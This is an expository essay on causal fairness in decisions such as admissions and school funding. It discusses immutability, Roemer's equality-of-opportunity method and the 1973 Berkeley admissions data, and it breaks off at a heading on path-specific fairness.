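# Causal fairness and the traits people cannot control, such as race, gender and disability

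## What causal fairness asks and why control over a trait matters

Causal fairness is a way of judging decisions about people, such as admissions, hiring and lending, by their causes. A comparison of admission rates can reveal a gap between two groups. Researchers in causal fairness also ask whether a protected attribute helped cause the gap, and by which routes. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or disability, whose influence on a decision is restricted by a law or a fairness rule. The field gained momentum in computer science and statistics around 2017, but it draws on a much older idea that such traits should not count against people because people do not control them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what "control" means here and how widely the idea applies.

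Suppose Dana, who is Black, applies to a selective college. Her race affected where her family could live and therefore which school she went to, and the school affected her score on an entrance test. The college considers only this score and admits everyone who gets 70 or more. Dana scored 66, so the college rejected her. No one there knew her race, but it may still have caused her rejection.

### Routes from race to a decision

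A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables someone assumes to influence which others. Dana's graph is a chain from race to schooling to score to admission. Schooling and score are mediators because they lie on the path from the protected attribute to the decision. An indirect effect passes through mediators, while a direct effect passes through no mediator in the graph. Here, a direct effect would mean that the college treated two applicants with the same score differently because of their race. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Dana's graph has no arrow straight from race to admission, so anyone who draws it that way is assuming that the college does not treat applicants differently in this way.

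Suppose that 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants went to well-funded schools, and that 70% of applicants from well-funded schools reach the college's cut-off, compared with 30% from poorly funded ones. The college then admits 62% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants, a gap of 16 percentage points. Now suppose the college also sets a higher bar for Black applicants, so that only 60% of those from well-funded schools and 20% of those from poorly funded ones clear it. Their admission rate drops to 36% and the gap grows to 26 points, 10 of which are a direct effect of race.

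An obvious remedy is to delete the race column from the applicants' files, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. The college can then no longer apply a different bar to each race, so the 10 points disappear. The other 16 remain because the rule that produced them used the score, not race, and the score already reflected the difference in schooling.

Deleting the column does not reliably remove the information in it, either. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. If the college used postcodes, perhaps because past students from some postcodes had dropped out more often, in a segregated city it would be sorting applicants partly by race without holding any record of race. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), imagine an electricity company that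 demands a €1,000 deposit from customers with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years, and €100 from their neighbours. The company does not know that most people in the first group have dark skin. A company that did know could use the same criteria to conceal deliberate discrimination.

A postcode can be a mediator too, if race affects where a family lives and the address affects the school. A mediator is a stage on a causal route, while a proxy is a source of information, whether or not it lies on any route. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) recommends protecting location jointly with race in fields with a history of discrimination by place, so that two otherwise similar applicants get similar decisions whatever their race and address. This protection would apply to a college that used postcodes, but it would not help Dana, whose college uses only scores.

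Race and admission can also be associated because they share a common cause, and this case is the easiest to get wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, draw a graph for hiring that resembles Dana's, except that a long historical process lies behind both a person's race and their family's socio-economic position at birth, and both of these affect education. Race and education are then linked partly because race affects education, and partly because the same history left families of different races with different amounts of money. The second link follows what statisticians call a back-door path, which runs backwards from race to history and then forwards through income to education. In the technical sense, this link is not an effect of race, because if we could change Dana's race without changing her family's income, that part of the gap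 would stay the same.

In the invented figures, suppose that race accounts for 15 of the 40 points of difference in schooling, and family income accounts for the other 25. A well-funded school raises the chance of reaching the cut-off by 40 points, so the indirect effect of race on admission is 6 points and the back-door association is 10. Mitchell and colleagues point out that causal definitions of fairness permit back-door paths, but definitions of health disparities include them. A college would therefore be held responsible for 6 points under the first kind of definition and 16 under the second.

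A common cause can also hide an effect. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical system that fires teachers based on the school's neighbourhood, which is the common cause here, and the starting level of the class. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. In poor neighbourhoods, the figures are 1% and 2%. Overall, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong classes, so a simple comparison shows no difference. The overall figures hide the 25% rate because few teachers have weak classes in rich neighbourhoods. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes, but only about 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

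### Asking how the decision would have gone

Judging Dana's own case, which group figures cannot settle, means asking how the college would have decided had she been white. The usual method has three steps. The first is to work out from the known facts what is particular to her. If pupils at poorly funded schools score 65 on average, her 66 is one point higher than her schooling predicts. That point reflects her talent, her work or her luck on the day, and it stays with her in the later steps. The second step is to change her race in the graph while leaving alone everything that race does not affect. The third is to follow the arrows from race and work out what else would change. If being white would have put her in a well-funded school, where the average is 75, her score would have been 76 and the college would have admitted her.

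This differs from changing only the entry for race in Dana's file, which tests for a direct effect. If an auditor changes only that entry, the score is still 66 and the college still turns her down.

Whether Dana would have gone to a better school had she been white depends on the causal graph. Sixty in every hundred Black applicants, Dana among them, went to poorly funded schools. If race accounts for 15 points of the schooling gap with family income held fixed, then 15 of those sixty would have gone to a well-funded school had they been white (assuming that being white would not have moved anyone from a well-funded school to a poorly funded one). Dana's chance of being one of the 15 is one in four. But someone might argue that discrimination lowered Black families' incomes, and so draw an arrow from race to family income. Income is then a mediator, all 40 points of the gap count as an effect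 of race, and Dana's chance rises to two in three, although nothing about her or her file has changed.

Data often cannot show which of the graphs is correct. *Causal Humility* (2026) runs three algorithms that infer causal graphs on a standard set of income data and compares the routes each finds from traits such as sex and race to salary. The resulting graphs differ, and one algorithm produces several directed routes from sex to salary. The paper recommends reporting what the evidence can and cannot support instead of giving a verdict of fair or unfair. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that variables like family income need not be downstream of race. It adds that treating them only as steps on a route from race makes them look like fixed features of a person, when they are conditions that a policy could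 change.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if everyone accepted the same graph. Nobody observes the schooling Dana would have had as a white child, so, as Mitchell and colleagues note, outsiders cannot confirm that a decision model has no direct effect on any individual unless they can inspect its inner workings. Statisticians also dispute whether "had she been white" describes a change definite enough for the question to have an answer.

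Two fairness requirements build on this kind of question. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute, and everything it causes, had been different. Path-specific fairness requires this only along the causal paths that a rule forbids, and someone has to decide which paths those are. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on educational testing, applies the same sort of question to a test taker's social class and sets two conditions on any answer. The causal graph must be accurate, and substantive and normative judgments must justify the pathways it permits. Better data would help meet the first condition, but the second is a moral matter, and people tend to address it by appealing to whether someone can control the trait.

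### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes the traditional principle that no one ought to lose out because of an attribute that they had no active role in acquiring, or that they cannot control or change. An attribute can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other, and American courts have added a third.

A trait may be *unchosen*, meaning the person did nothing to acquire it. It may be *unchangeable*, meaning the person cannot now get rid of it, whatever its origin. Or it may be "too important for anyone to be asked to change", as Clarke (2015) puts it in *Against Immutability*. Clarke traces the success of this last idea to recent cases in which gay rights advocates answered the objection that sexual orientation might be changeable by arguing that it did not matter whether it was. Seven traits fare quite differently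 under the three readings.

| Trait | Unchosen? | Unchangeable by the person? | Too important to be asked to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Disputed, since people can transition | Yes |
| Disability | Usually, though some disabilities follow from past choices | Depends on the condition | For some people; others would welcome a cure |
| Age | Yes | Yes, though it changes by itself | The question hardly arises |
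| Religion | Mostly, in childhood; less so for an adult | No | Yes, a standard example |
| Native talent | Yes | Yes, though training builds on it | For some people |
| Parental income | Yes | Yes for the child; parents and governments can change it | No |

Only race clearly passes every test. Religion clearly fails the second test but easily passes the third. Parental income passes the second test but fails the third, since a child neither chose it nor can change it, yet few students would feel they had lost part of themselves if their parents' pay rose. Disability has mixed results on every test. Wachter notes that liver disease caused by alcoholism and injuries from a car accident may result from a person's own behaviour, but that we might still want to protect people with these conditions from discrimination.

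None of the three lists matches the traits that institutions refuse to consider. Universities select for intelligence and talent, which nobody chose, but refuse to consider an applicant's religion, which a believer could in theory give up. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius use these examples to argue that immutability cannot be the whole explanation. The third reading explains why religion is off limits, but not why talent is allowed, because mathematical or musical ability can be as central to someone's sense of self as a faith. Clarke objects more generally that the newer idea requires courts to judge which traits are important and brings back the older idea's judgments about blame.

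The case of parental income also suggests that being unchosen is not enough to make a trait a suspect ground. Parental income is one of the clearest examples of an unchosen trait, and Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists "property" and "birth" among its forbidden grounds. Yet Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that lawmakers may only gradually come to recognise socio-economic status as a suspect ground.

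### Which traits to protect, and which consequences may count

People who say that Dana's rejection was unfair because she did not choose her race may be answering either of two questions: which attributes a rule should protect, or which consequences of a protected attribute may still affect a decision. Mitchell and colleagues treat deciding which attributes are sensitive as a separate choice from deciding which causal paths from those attributes are acceptable. In ordinary argument, people confuse the two questions because "she could not help it" seems to answer both.

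Two members of the admissions committee could accept the same causal graph and agree that race deserves protection because nobody chooses it, yet still disagree about whether the college may use the score. One thinks it may, because the score measures how well prepared an applicant is for the course. The other replies that Dana had no more say over her school than over her race, so the college should not hold the effects of that school against her.

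Each of them has a problem. The argument for discounting the score is hard to limit, because talent also raises scores and nobody chose that either. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about wages. If pay follows productive contribution, and contribution depends partly on natural talent, then pay depends partly on luck, and it becomes difficult to say what people deserve when nobody can separate the luck from the rest. Luck egalitarians, who hold that unchosen disadvantages are unjust, have to address this directly, since a college that removed everything unchosen from its scores might have very little left to rank.

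The member who would keep the score relies on its relevance, but relevance alone is not enough to justify using information about a person. An employer who expects some women to take maternity leave may find sex relevant to profit, as Wachter notes in reviewing the legal literature, but the law still forbids the employer to act on it. So this member needs another reason why race may not count even where it predicts something, while a score that race has helped to shape may.

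Courts already answer the two questions separately for religion. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that in Europe the freedom to hold a belief is close to absolute, but judges weigh the wearing of religious clothing, which follows from the belief, against interests such as workplace neutrality. Some consequences of a protected attribute may therefore still count against a person.

Lack of control could also be the wrong answer to the question of which traits to protect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that legal scholars usually prefer other grounds, such as the irrelevance of a trait to the decision or the need to protect groups that have long suffered prejudice and exclusion. Those grounds would explain why religion is protected and talent is not. Kuppler and colleagues complain that fairness metrics leave it unclear why certain attributes are protected and others are not.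 The nine cases that follow, most of them about students, test whether lack of control can answer either question.

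## School spending when race or parental education is the uncontrolled circumstance

The admissions committee that rejected Dana could only decide how to interpret her test score, after most of her schooling was over. A government that funds schools can act earlier, by spending more on children who start at a disadvantage. It still has to decide which disadvantages count, and how much of the remaining difference in results to attribute to the children themselves. The economists Julian Betts and John Roemer calculated what such a policy would have required in the United States. Their answer depended heavily on whether they treated race or parental education as the circumstance children could not control.

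### Brute luck and responsible choice

The calculation rests on luck egalitarianism, which objects to unchosen disadvantages but accepts inequality that comes from choices people are responsible for. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) traces the view from the work of John Rawls through papers by Ronald Dworkin in 1981 and by Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen in 1989. Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of the view, named it in 1999.

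Dworkin distinguished "brute luck", which is unavoidable, from "option luck", the result of a gamble someone chose to take or could have insured against. A child born into a poor family has bad brute luck, while an adult who loses a month's pay at roulette has bad option luck and, on this view, is owed no compensation. Dworkin also held people responsible for their tastes but not for their resources, which he took to include talents, genes and family. A man who is glad to love champagne gets no extra money to buy it, though an addict who would rather be rid of his craving might. Arneson and Cohen thought we should separate choice from luck in tastes as well as resources, so someone who could not help acquiring an expensive taste also has a claim to compensation.

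Governments can redistribute money but not talents or parents. Dworkin proposed imagining that people buy insurance against a bad start in life before they know who they will be. Roemer and Trannoy show that this insurance can leave the disadvantaged person with less money. In their example, Bob is handicapped and gets half as much welfare as Andrea from the same amount of money. People who don't know which of the two they will be, and who want the highest expected welfare, will choose to have more money if they turn out to be Andrea, because she gets more welfare from it. Andrea ends up with two-thirds of the wealth and Bob with one-third.

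Holding people responsible for their preferences also raises a problem. Roemer (2002), in an article also titled *Equality of opportunity*, asks why a child who is not responsible for her family should be responsible for the attitudes it gave her. If her parents never saw the point of homework, her own lack of interest in it is partly their doing. With his method, Roemer tries to hold people responsible for effort while allowing for this influence.

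### Effort as rank within a type

Roemer first chooses an outcome to equalise, such as wages, and a policy that can affect it, such as school spending. He then lists the circumstances, which are facts about people that they cannot control or that society does not wish to hold them responsible for. Race and parental education qualify because people do not choose them. People with the same circumstances form a type. Whatever else affects the outcome counts as effort.

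Roemer compares effort across types by each person's rank within their own type, and treats two people at the same rank as having tried equally hard. Suppose we could measure effort directly, and it ran from 1 to 2 among advantaged children and from 0.25 to 1.25 among disadvantaged ones. A disadvantaged child who scored 1.25 would have tried as hard as anyone in her type, while an advantaged child with the same score would be only a quarter of the way up the range for his. Roemer uses rank because he argues that the spread of effort within a type is a feature of the type, for which no individual in it is to blame. If more effort always means a better outcome, he does not need to observe effort, because ranking people by outcome within each type gives the same order.

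An equal-opportunity policy should then give people at the same rank the same outcome, whatever their type. No policy is likely to do this at every rank, so Roemer takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank and chooses the policy that maximises the average of these outcomes. In symbols, the policy φ should maximise ∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(p, φ) dp, where vₜ(p, φ) is the outcome of people at rank p in type t.

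In an invented example, a country has equal numbers of pupils with and without a graduate parent, and spends $6,000 a year on each pupil. Every extra $1,000 raises a pupil's test score by 5 points.

| Rank within type | Graduate parent, equal spending | No graduate parent, equal spending | Either type, after moving $2,000 per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 50th percentile | 70 | 50 | 60 |
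| 75th percentile | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Two pupils in the table score 60 under equal spending, but Roemer does not regard them as equals. The one without a graduate parent is at the 75th percentile of her type, so he compares her with the graduate's child at the same percentile, who scored 80. Moving $2,000 per pupil from graduates' children to the other type closes that gap and raises the average of the lower scores at each percentile from 50 to 60. The overall average is 60 either way, so a planner who cared only about that would have no reason to move the money. The 20-point gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of each type remains, because Roemer attributes it to effort.

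If $1,000 raised a pupil's score by only 2 points, the country would have to move $5,000 per pupil, leaving $1,000 for each graduate's child and $11,000 for every other child. The spending ratio would rise from 2:1 to 11:1, even though the initial gap in scores was the same.

Roemer's method does not require a causal graph, because it counts any difference between types at the same rank as circumstance, whichever causal path produced it. If Dana's race defined her type, Roemer would count the whole 16-point gap in admissions against the college's rule, including the 10 points that came from family income. Within a type, anything the planner has not listed as a circumstance counts as effort, including talent and luck. Roemer calls this assumption conservative and says it makes his policies less generous to disadvantaged types than they ought to be.

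### Nine times the spending

Betts and Roemer (2005), in *Equalizing Opportunity for Racial and Socioeconomic Groups in the United States*, applied the method with school spending as the policy and wages as the outcome, using a survey that followed young American men from the 1960s into working life. In an earlier version of the work, described in Roemer's article, they used spending per pupil in the district where each man had lived at 16 and his wage at 30. From these they estimated how much spending raised wages at each rank of each type, then solved for the budget that best satisfied the rule.

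When race was the only circumstance and no race could receive less than the national average, the policy would have required spending nine times as much per head on Black students as on white students, and would have lowered the total wage bill by about 5%. When parental education was the circumstance and race was ignored, the policy would have raised the wage bill by about 2%, because school spending seemed to do slightly more for children of less educated parents. But that policy would have done almost nothing to equalise wages across races.

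Roemer's article gives the earlier version's figures in more detail. The average of the budgets below is $2,500 per pupil in 1989 dollars, roughly what American schools spent in the late 1960s.

| Circumstances used | Type | Spending per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Parental education | Less than 8 years | $5,360 |
| | Between 8 and 12 years | $3,620 |
| | 12 years | $1,880 |
| | More than 12 years | $1,110 |
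| Race and parental education | Black, 10 years or less | $8,840 |
| | Black, more than 10 years | $16,260 |
| | White, 12 years or less | $2,610 |
| | White, more than 12 years | $679 |

Black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth of the men in the data. Roemer calculates that they would still have made up 35.3% under the budget based on parental education alone, even with about five times as much spent on the least advantaged type as on the most advantaged.

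In the lower half of the table, Black children with better-educated parents get nearly twice as much money as Black children with less educated parents. According to Roemer, this is because extra spending seemed to do very little for the less advantaged Black group, and because the more advantaged group was small, so raising its wages was cheap. The budget therefore shows where money would do most for the objective, not how disadvantaged each group is. Readers who expect compensation to follow need may find this result hard to accept.

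The direction of Betts and Roemer's result is much more certain than the size of the ratio, which they put at nine. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing samples from the data many times and recalculating, and even the lower bound called for large transfers between races. An earlier paper of theirs, *Equalizing educational opportunity through educational finance reform*, held total spending fixed and put the ratio at six to ten. Waltenberg and Vandenberghe (2007), in *What does it take to achieve equality of opportunity in education?*, cite a 2004 version in which the ratio ranged from 8 to 80.

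The size is so uncertain because spending had such a weak relationship with earnings, as in the invented country where $1,000 bought only 2 points. For both races, a 10% increase in spending per pupil went with only about a 1.2% increase in earnings. At that rate, doubling spending on a child raises his later wage by about 8%. Roemer says that economists did not fully understand why the link was so weak, and that a stronger one would shrink the ratios. Waltenberg and Vandenberghe found a similarly weak link between spending and test scores in Brazil, where equalising opportunity by social background would have meant multiplying spending on the lowest-achieving pupils by 6.8. They could reduce the financial transfer by about 23% by also redistributing things a budget does not buy directly, such as able classmates and well-run schools.

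Later studies of actual reforms suggest that money does more than Betts and Roemer found. Biasi (2019), in *School Finance Equalization Increases Intergenerational Mobility*, used 13 reforms in 20 states and found that equalising revenue between districts had a large effect on mobility, especially for low-income students. Lafortune, Rothstein and Schanzenbach, in *School finance reform and the distribution of student achievement*, found that reforms after 1990 gradually raised achievement in low-income districts relative to richer ones. Neither result can be used directly in the calculation, since the outcomes differ, but a ratio based on recent cohorts would probably be well below nine.

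The other finding, that a race-blind policy leaves racial wage gaps mostly unchanged, seems more robust to me than it first appears from the ratio.

How much school spending based on parental education would reduce racial inequality depends on how far race and parental education overlap, and a larger effect of spending would not increase that overlap. Roemer applies this to affirmative action, at a time when American institutions were moving from race to socioeconomic status. He thinks reducing racial inequality appears to require policies that mention race, although he allows that some other mix of characteristics might come close. That possibility later mattered in the Harvard admissions litigation.

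### What real reforms did

Many American states have since run something like the race-blind policy, rewriting their funding formulas from the 1970s onwards to send more money to poorer districts. Rauscher and Fiel (2026), in *School finance reforms made funding more equal by income*, built a database of reforms in 40 states between 1990 and 2017, identified those that helped poorer districts most, and tracked funding up to 2022. Funding rose by over $1,300 more per pupil in low-income districts than in high-income ones, enough to eliminate or slightly reverse the 1990 gap.

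By contrast, the racial and ethnic gaps widened. Funding rose by $740 more per pupil in districts with few Black students than in districts with many, and the difference for Hispanic students was $1,100. The American Educational Research Association's announcement, *State School Finance Reforms Increased Racial and Ethnic Funding Inequities*, gives $900 and $1,000 for the same two gaps, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but both sources show an increase.

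Rauscher and Fiel expected the reforms to reduce racial inequality in school spending too, because race and income are correlated. They suggest several reasons why this did not happen. Some districts with many Black or Hispanic students are underfunded without being among the poorest, so a formula based on income misses them. Legislators added clauses that protected rich districts from losing money, and those districts could also raise local taxes. In states with little overlap between racial and economic segregation, spending rose in districts with many Black students, but it rose by a similar amount elsewhere.

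In their simulation, Betts and Roemer assumed that the extra money would reach every child of less educated parents, and found that the racial wage gap would remain anyway. The real reforms failed differently, because the extra money often did not reach the districts where Black children were concentrated.

### From school budgets to predictions

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, adapted Roemer's rule to software that makes predictions about people. If an employer uses software to set salaries, for example, the software is the policy, and the circumstances are race, sex and other features that people shouldn't be held responsible for. A person's effort is defined as the salary she ought to get given the things she is responsible for, such as her education and experience. Her "advantage" is her actual salary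 minus that amount, so it is positive if the software overpays her. A fair system gives people with the same effort the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their circumstances.

"The same effort" can mean the same amount or the same rank within a group, and Heidari and colleagues show the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If effort means amount, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects. If it means rank, Alice and Ben should have equal prospects, because she has the most education among the women and he has the most among the men. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

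Heidari and colleagues associate the comparison of amounts with Rawls. Under his principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. The principle allows talent to affect who gets a position. Rawls did not think anyone deserves their talents, but he dealt with the resulting inequality through a separate rule, the difference principle, which permits unequal rewards only if they benefit the worst-off. A luck egalitarian sees talent as brute luck too and can include it among the circumstances.

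In a study of income tax, Roemer and his colleagues found that, with parental education as the only circumstance, the tax rate that best equalised opportunities for income was 65% in the United States and zero in Sweden. When they added IQ as a circumstance, the rates rose to 72% and 26%. Anyone who agrees with Rawls on talent would leave IQ out and use the lower rates.

Heidari and colleagues also use their framework to show the moral assumptions behind existing fairness measures. Equality of odds requires a lender's software, for example, to make mistakes at the same rate in each group, both among people who would repay and among those who would not. It matches the Rawlsian rule if people's ability to meet this standard, whether they would repay, is a fair measure of what they deserve, which is doubtful where past injustice affected their finances. Predictive value parity requires that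 the same share of people the software predicts will repay actually do so in each group. Heidari and colleagues derive it from the luck egalitarian rule by treating people as accountable for the prediction itself. They compare this to drink-driving law, which punishes drivers for the risk they took whether or not they crashed.

The second derivation only loosely follows Roemer. A yes-or-no prediction has two values, which Heidari and colleagues treat as two ranks. But if the software predicts that 60% of one group and 30% of another will repay, the person in the middle of the first group gets a yes and the person in the middle of the second gets a no, even though Roemer would treat them as equals.

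### Whether ranks can measure effort

Critics of luck egalitarianism often object that circumstances shape effort itself. Comparing people only within their type answers this objection for the circumstances that define the types, but not for any others. If race is the only circumstance, a Black surgeon's son and a Black child in foster care belong to the same type, and if the surgeon's son earns more, the difference is attributed to his greater effort. Dividing the types by more circumstances helps, but there is no obvious place to stop. Waltenberg and Vandenberghe, who studied pupils mostly aged about 14, admit that the argument could be extended until circumstances explained everything and the only fair result was equal scores. They reply that 14-year-olds, unlike five-year-olds, are partly responsible for their effort.

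Roemer replies that a government can act on circumstances that nearly everyone agrees are beyond a child's control, such as having poorly educated parents, without settling the problem of free will, and that even a short list of these leads to large transfers. This is a good argument for moving money towards disadvantaged children, but it is less helpful in deciding how much to move, because adding race to the list changed the budget enormously.

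David Jenkins objects that comparing people across types assumes we can compare the efforts of people in radically unequal circumstances. A girl who ranks near the top of a poor type while working evenings to support her family may have done something that nobody at the same rank in a rich type had to do. Roemer could answer that comparing raw results would treat her even worse. That answer would support ranks as the better of two rough measures, but it would not show that equal ranks mean equal effort.

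Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, doubt that effort and circumstance can be separated even in one person's life. They imagine a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practises hard. Her family notices and trains her, and she responds by practising harder. Her success is due to both her family and her own work, and no one could say how much is due to each. They add that there is nothing wrong with acrobats raising acrobats, but that unfairness arises when someone's background helps or hinders them in almost every field.

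They credit Roemer with avoiding the need to divide up the child's success, since he compares her only with other circus children. But they object that this leaves no way to choose between the best of one type and the best of another, which they liken to choosing between apples and oranges. Roemer's partial answer is that people at the same rank within their types are tied. That is enough for a school budget, where the government sets an amount for each type and need not rank all the children together. An employer with one vacancy and two people at the top of their types would need another way to decide.

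### Anderson's attack and the employer's complaint

In her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson objects to the whole project of sorting luck from choice. She argues that luck egalitarians would abandon people whose troubles are their own fault, such as an uninsured driver hurt in a crash he caused. They would also insult the people they help, since the state would have to tell them it was compensating them for being less gifted or attractive than others. Officials would have to pry into people's lives to find out who was to blame for what. Anderson thinks equality should be about ending oppression and letting people live as equal citizens, which includes guaranteeing everyone the means to do so, however badly they have chosen.

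Some luck egalitarians accept the point about the driver but reply that fairness is only one value, and that a decent society would also recognize a duty to meet basic needs. Roemer's method also avoids part of the charge of prying, because officials need to know only a child's type, not how hard she tried. It answers the charge of abandonment less well. A low score gives a pupil no special claim if pupils at the same rank in every other type score just as low, so a country could satisfy Roemer's rule even if some children of every type left school barely able to read. Anderson would call that a failure regardless of what the children had done.

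Employers have a more practical objection. As Arif Khan and colleagues put it, they need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. Banks likewise need borrowers who will repay. The further a ranking departs from actual qualifications, the less useful it is to them. This objection hardly applies to school spending, which is meant to build qualifications, but it grows stronger as people get older and decisions depend more on what they can already do.

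Arif Khan and colleagues suggest a compromise. A law firm could require a paralegal certificate, which it needs, and then choose whom to interview by lottery from everyone who has one. They think a college can go further, because it exists partly to develop ability and shares the cost with its students. They recommend that it rank applicants against others from similar circumstances and admit the best of each group. That might not help Dana much. Her 66 is only one point above the average for poorly funded schools, so she would get in only if the college had room for nearly half of the applicants from schools like hers.

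## Berkeley graduate admissions in 1973 and the choice of department

It was fairly easy to say that Dana should not have to answer for her schooling, because children do not choose their schools, but graduate students do choose a department. For the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In a 1975 article in *Science*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell reported that admission rates differed significantly between the sexes in few departments, and that about as many of those favoured women as favoured men. Once they allowed for department, they found a small overall bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

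Sex therefore seems to have affected admission mainly through the applicants' own choice of department. If they chose freely, the university may not have been at fault. But if something steered women towards crowded departments, their lower admission rate looks like another consequence of a trait they did not choose.

### Departments A and F

Most people now use figures for the six largest departments, which are identified by letter. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, these departments admitted 44.5% of 2,691 men and 30.4% of 1,835 women, a gap of 14 points, which is wider than in the university as a whole.

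| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Departments A and F illustrate what happened. A admitted 512 men and 89 women, and F admitted 22 men and 24 women. Together they admitted 534 of 1,198 male applicants (45%) and 113 of 449 female applicants (25%). Women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a much lower rate in the two combined, because 69% of these men had applied to A, while 76% of the women had applied to F, which rejected more than 90% of its applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

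### Splitting the gap into two effects

The usual causal graph has an arrow from sex to department, another from department to admission, and a third straight from sex to admission. To isolate the third arrow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl imagined that all the women kept their choice of department but changed the sex on their application forms. If departments then treated them as they treated men, the change in the women's admission rate would be the direct effect of sex. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the general formula, which for Berkeley comes to

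direct effect = Σ_d [P(admit | d, man) − P(admit | d, woman)] × P(d | woman),

where d runs over the departments.

At men's rates, the six departments would have admitted about 555 women instead of 557. The direct effect is therefore a tenth of a percentage point in women's favour, and the whole 14-point gap is an indirect effect through department. The differences within departments are larger. With those rates, A would have admitted about 22 fewer women, C and E together about 32 more, and the other three together 12 fewer. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that biases in opposite directions can cancel in this way, so a direct effect of zero does not show that each department was fair.

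The size of the effect also depends on whose choices stay fixed. If the men had kept their departments but been treated as women, their admission rate would have risen from 44.5% to about 52%, so by this measure being a man lowered their rate by 7 points. The two answers differ because women's largest advantage was in department A, where 31% of the men applied but only 6% of the women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight each department by its total number of applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women. None of the three calculations shows a direct effect in favour of men.

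### What the department figures leave open

All of this assumes that nothing else affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, suggesting that state of residence might affect both. Preparation for a particular subject might too. An invented breakdown of department A shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the men who applied there were strong candidates, compared with 90% of the women, perhaps because only very well-prepared women risked applying.

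| Applicants to A (invented breakdown) | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 89% |
| Weak | 29% | 19% |
| All | 62% | 82% |

The bottom row matches the real figures, yet in this version the department discriminated against women at both levels.

Bhadane and colleagues ask what the data can establish if such hidden causes are possible. They use limits that other researchers had derived for the direct effect of sex within a department. With A's figures, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chance of admission by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points. The range is so wide because it covers everyone in the data, and nobody knows how A would have treated the majority who never applied there. They conclude that the data are consistent with either no direct discrimination or some, and they call the question of fairness "undecidable". Bickel and his co-authors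 may well be right about the committees, but their verdict depends on an assumption about applicants' qualifications that cannot be tested with the published figures.

### Whether women chose their departments

If the assumption holds and the whole gap came through department, one view is that the university did not treat women unfairly. The applicants were adults with degrees who knew, or could have found out, that some departments were harder to enter than others. The committee in F admitted 46 of its 714 applicants, and it could hardly have admitted more women on the grounds that other departments had more room. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, take this view at least for the purpose of their example, where they state that the effect of gender through department choice is not unfair.

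Bickel and his co-authors were less comfortable with the choice of department, even though they thought the committees had generally behaved fairly. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards more crowded, less well-funded fields, often with poorer job prospects. A woman whose school had discouraged her from taking mathematics at fifteen could not easily apply to an engineering department at twenty-two. Another might have wanted to study literature and never considered engineering, but her upbringing may have shaped that preference. Roemer's question about the child whose parents never saw the point of homework applies to her too.

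A department's own behaviour can also deter women from applying. In *Why Women in Science Are Still Controversial after Thirty Years*, a scientist recalls asking the chair of a Stanford department in 1968 why it had offered her no funding. He said that the department did not normally admit married women, because they were likely to have children and "waste" their education, and that it had admitted her only because of her very high grades and test scores. This is one person's memory, and Berkeley had offered her funding. But if departments like that were common, women who heard about them would have applied elsewhere, and their absence from the applicant pool would look like their own preference.

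The single arrow from sex to department combines all these explanations. Someone who wanted to excuse the effect of a taste for literature but not the effect of a hostile department chair would need a graph with a separate path for each, and data on both. The Berkeley data record only sex, department and decision.

### Path-specific fairness

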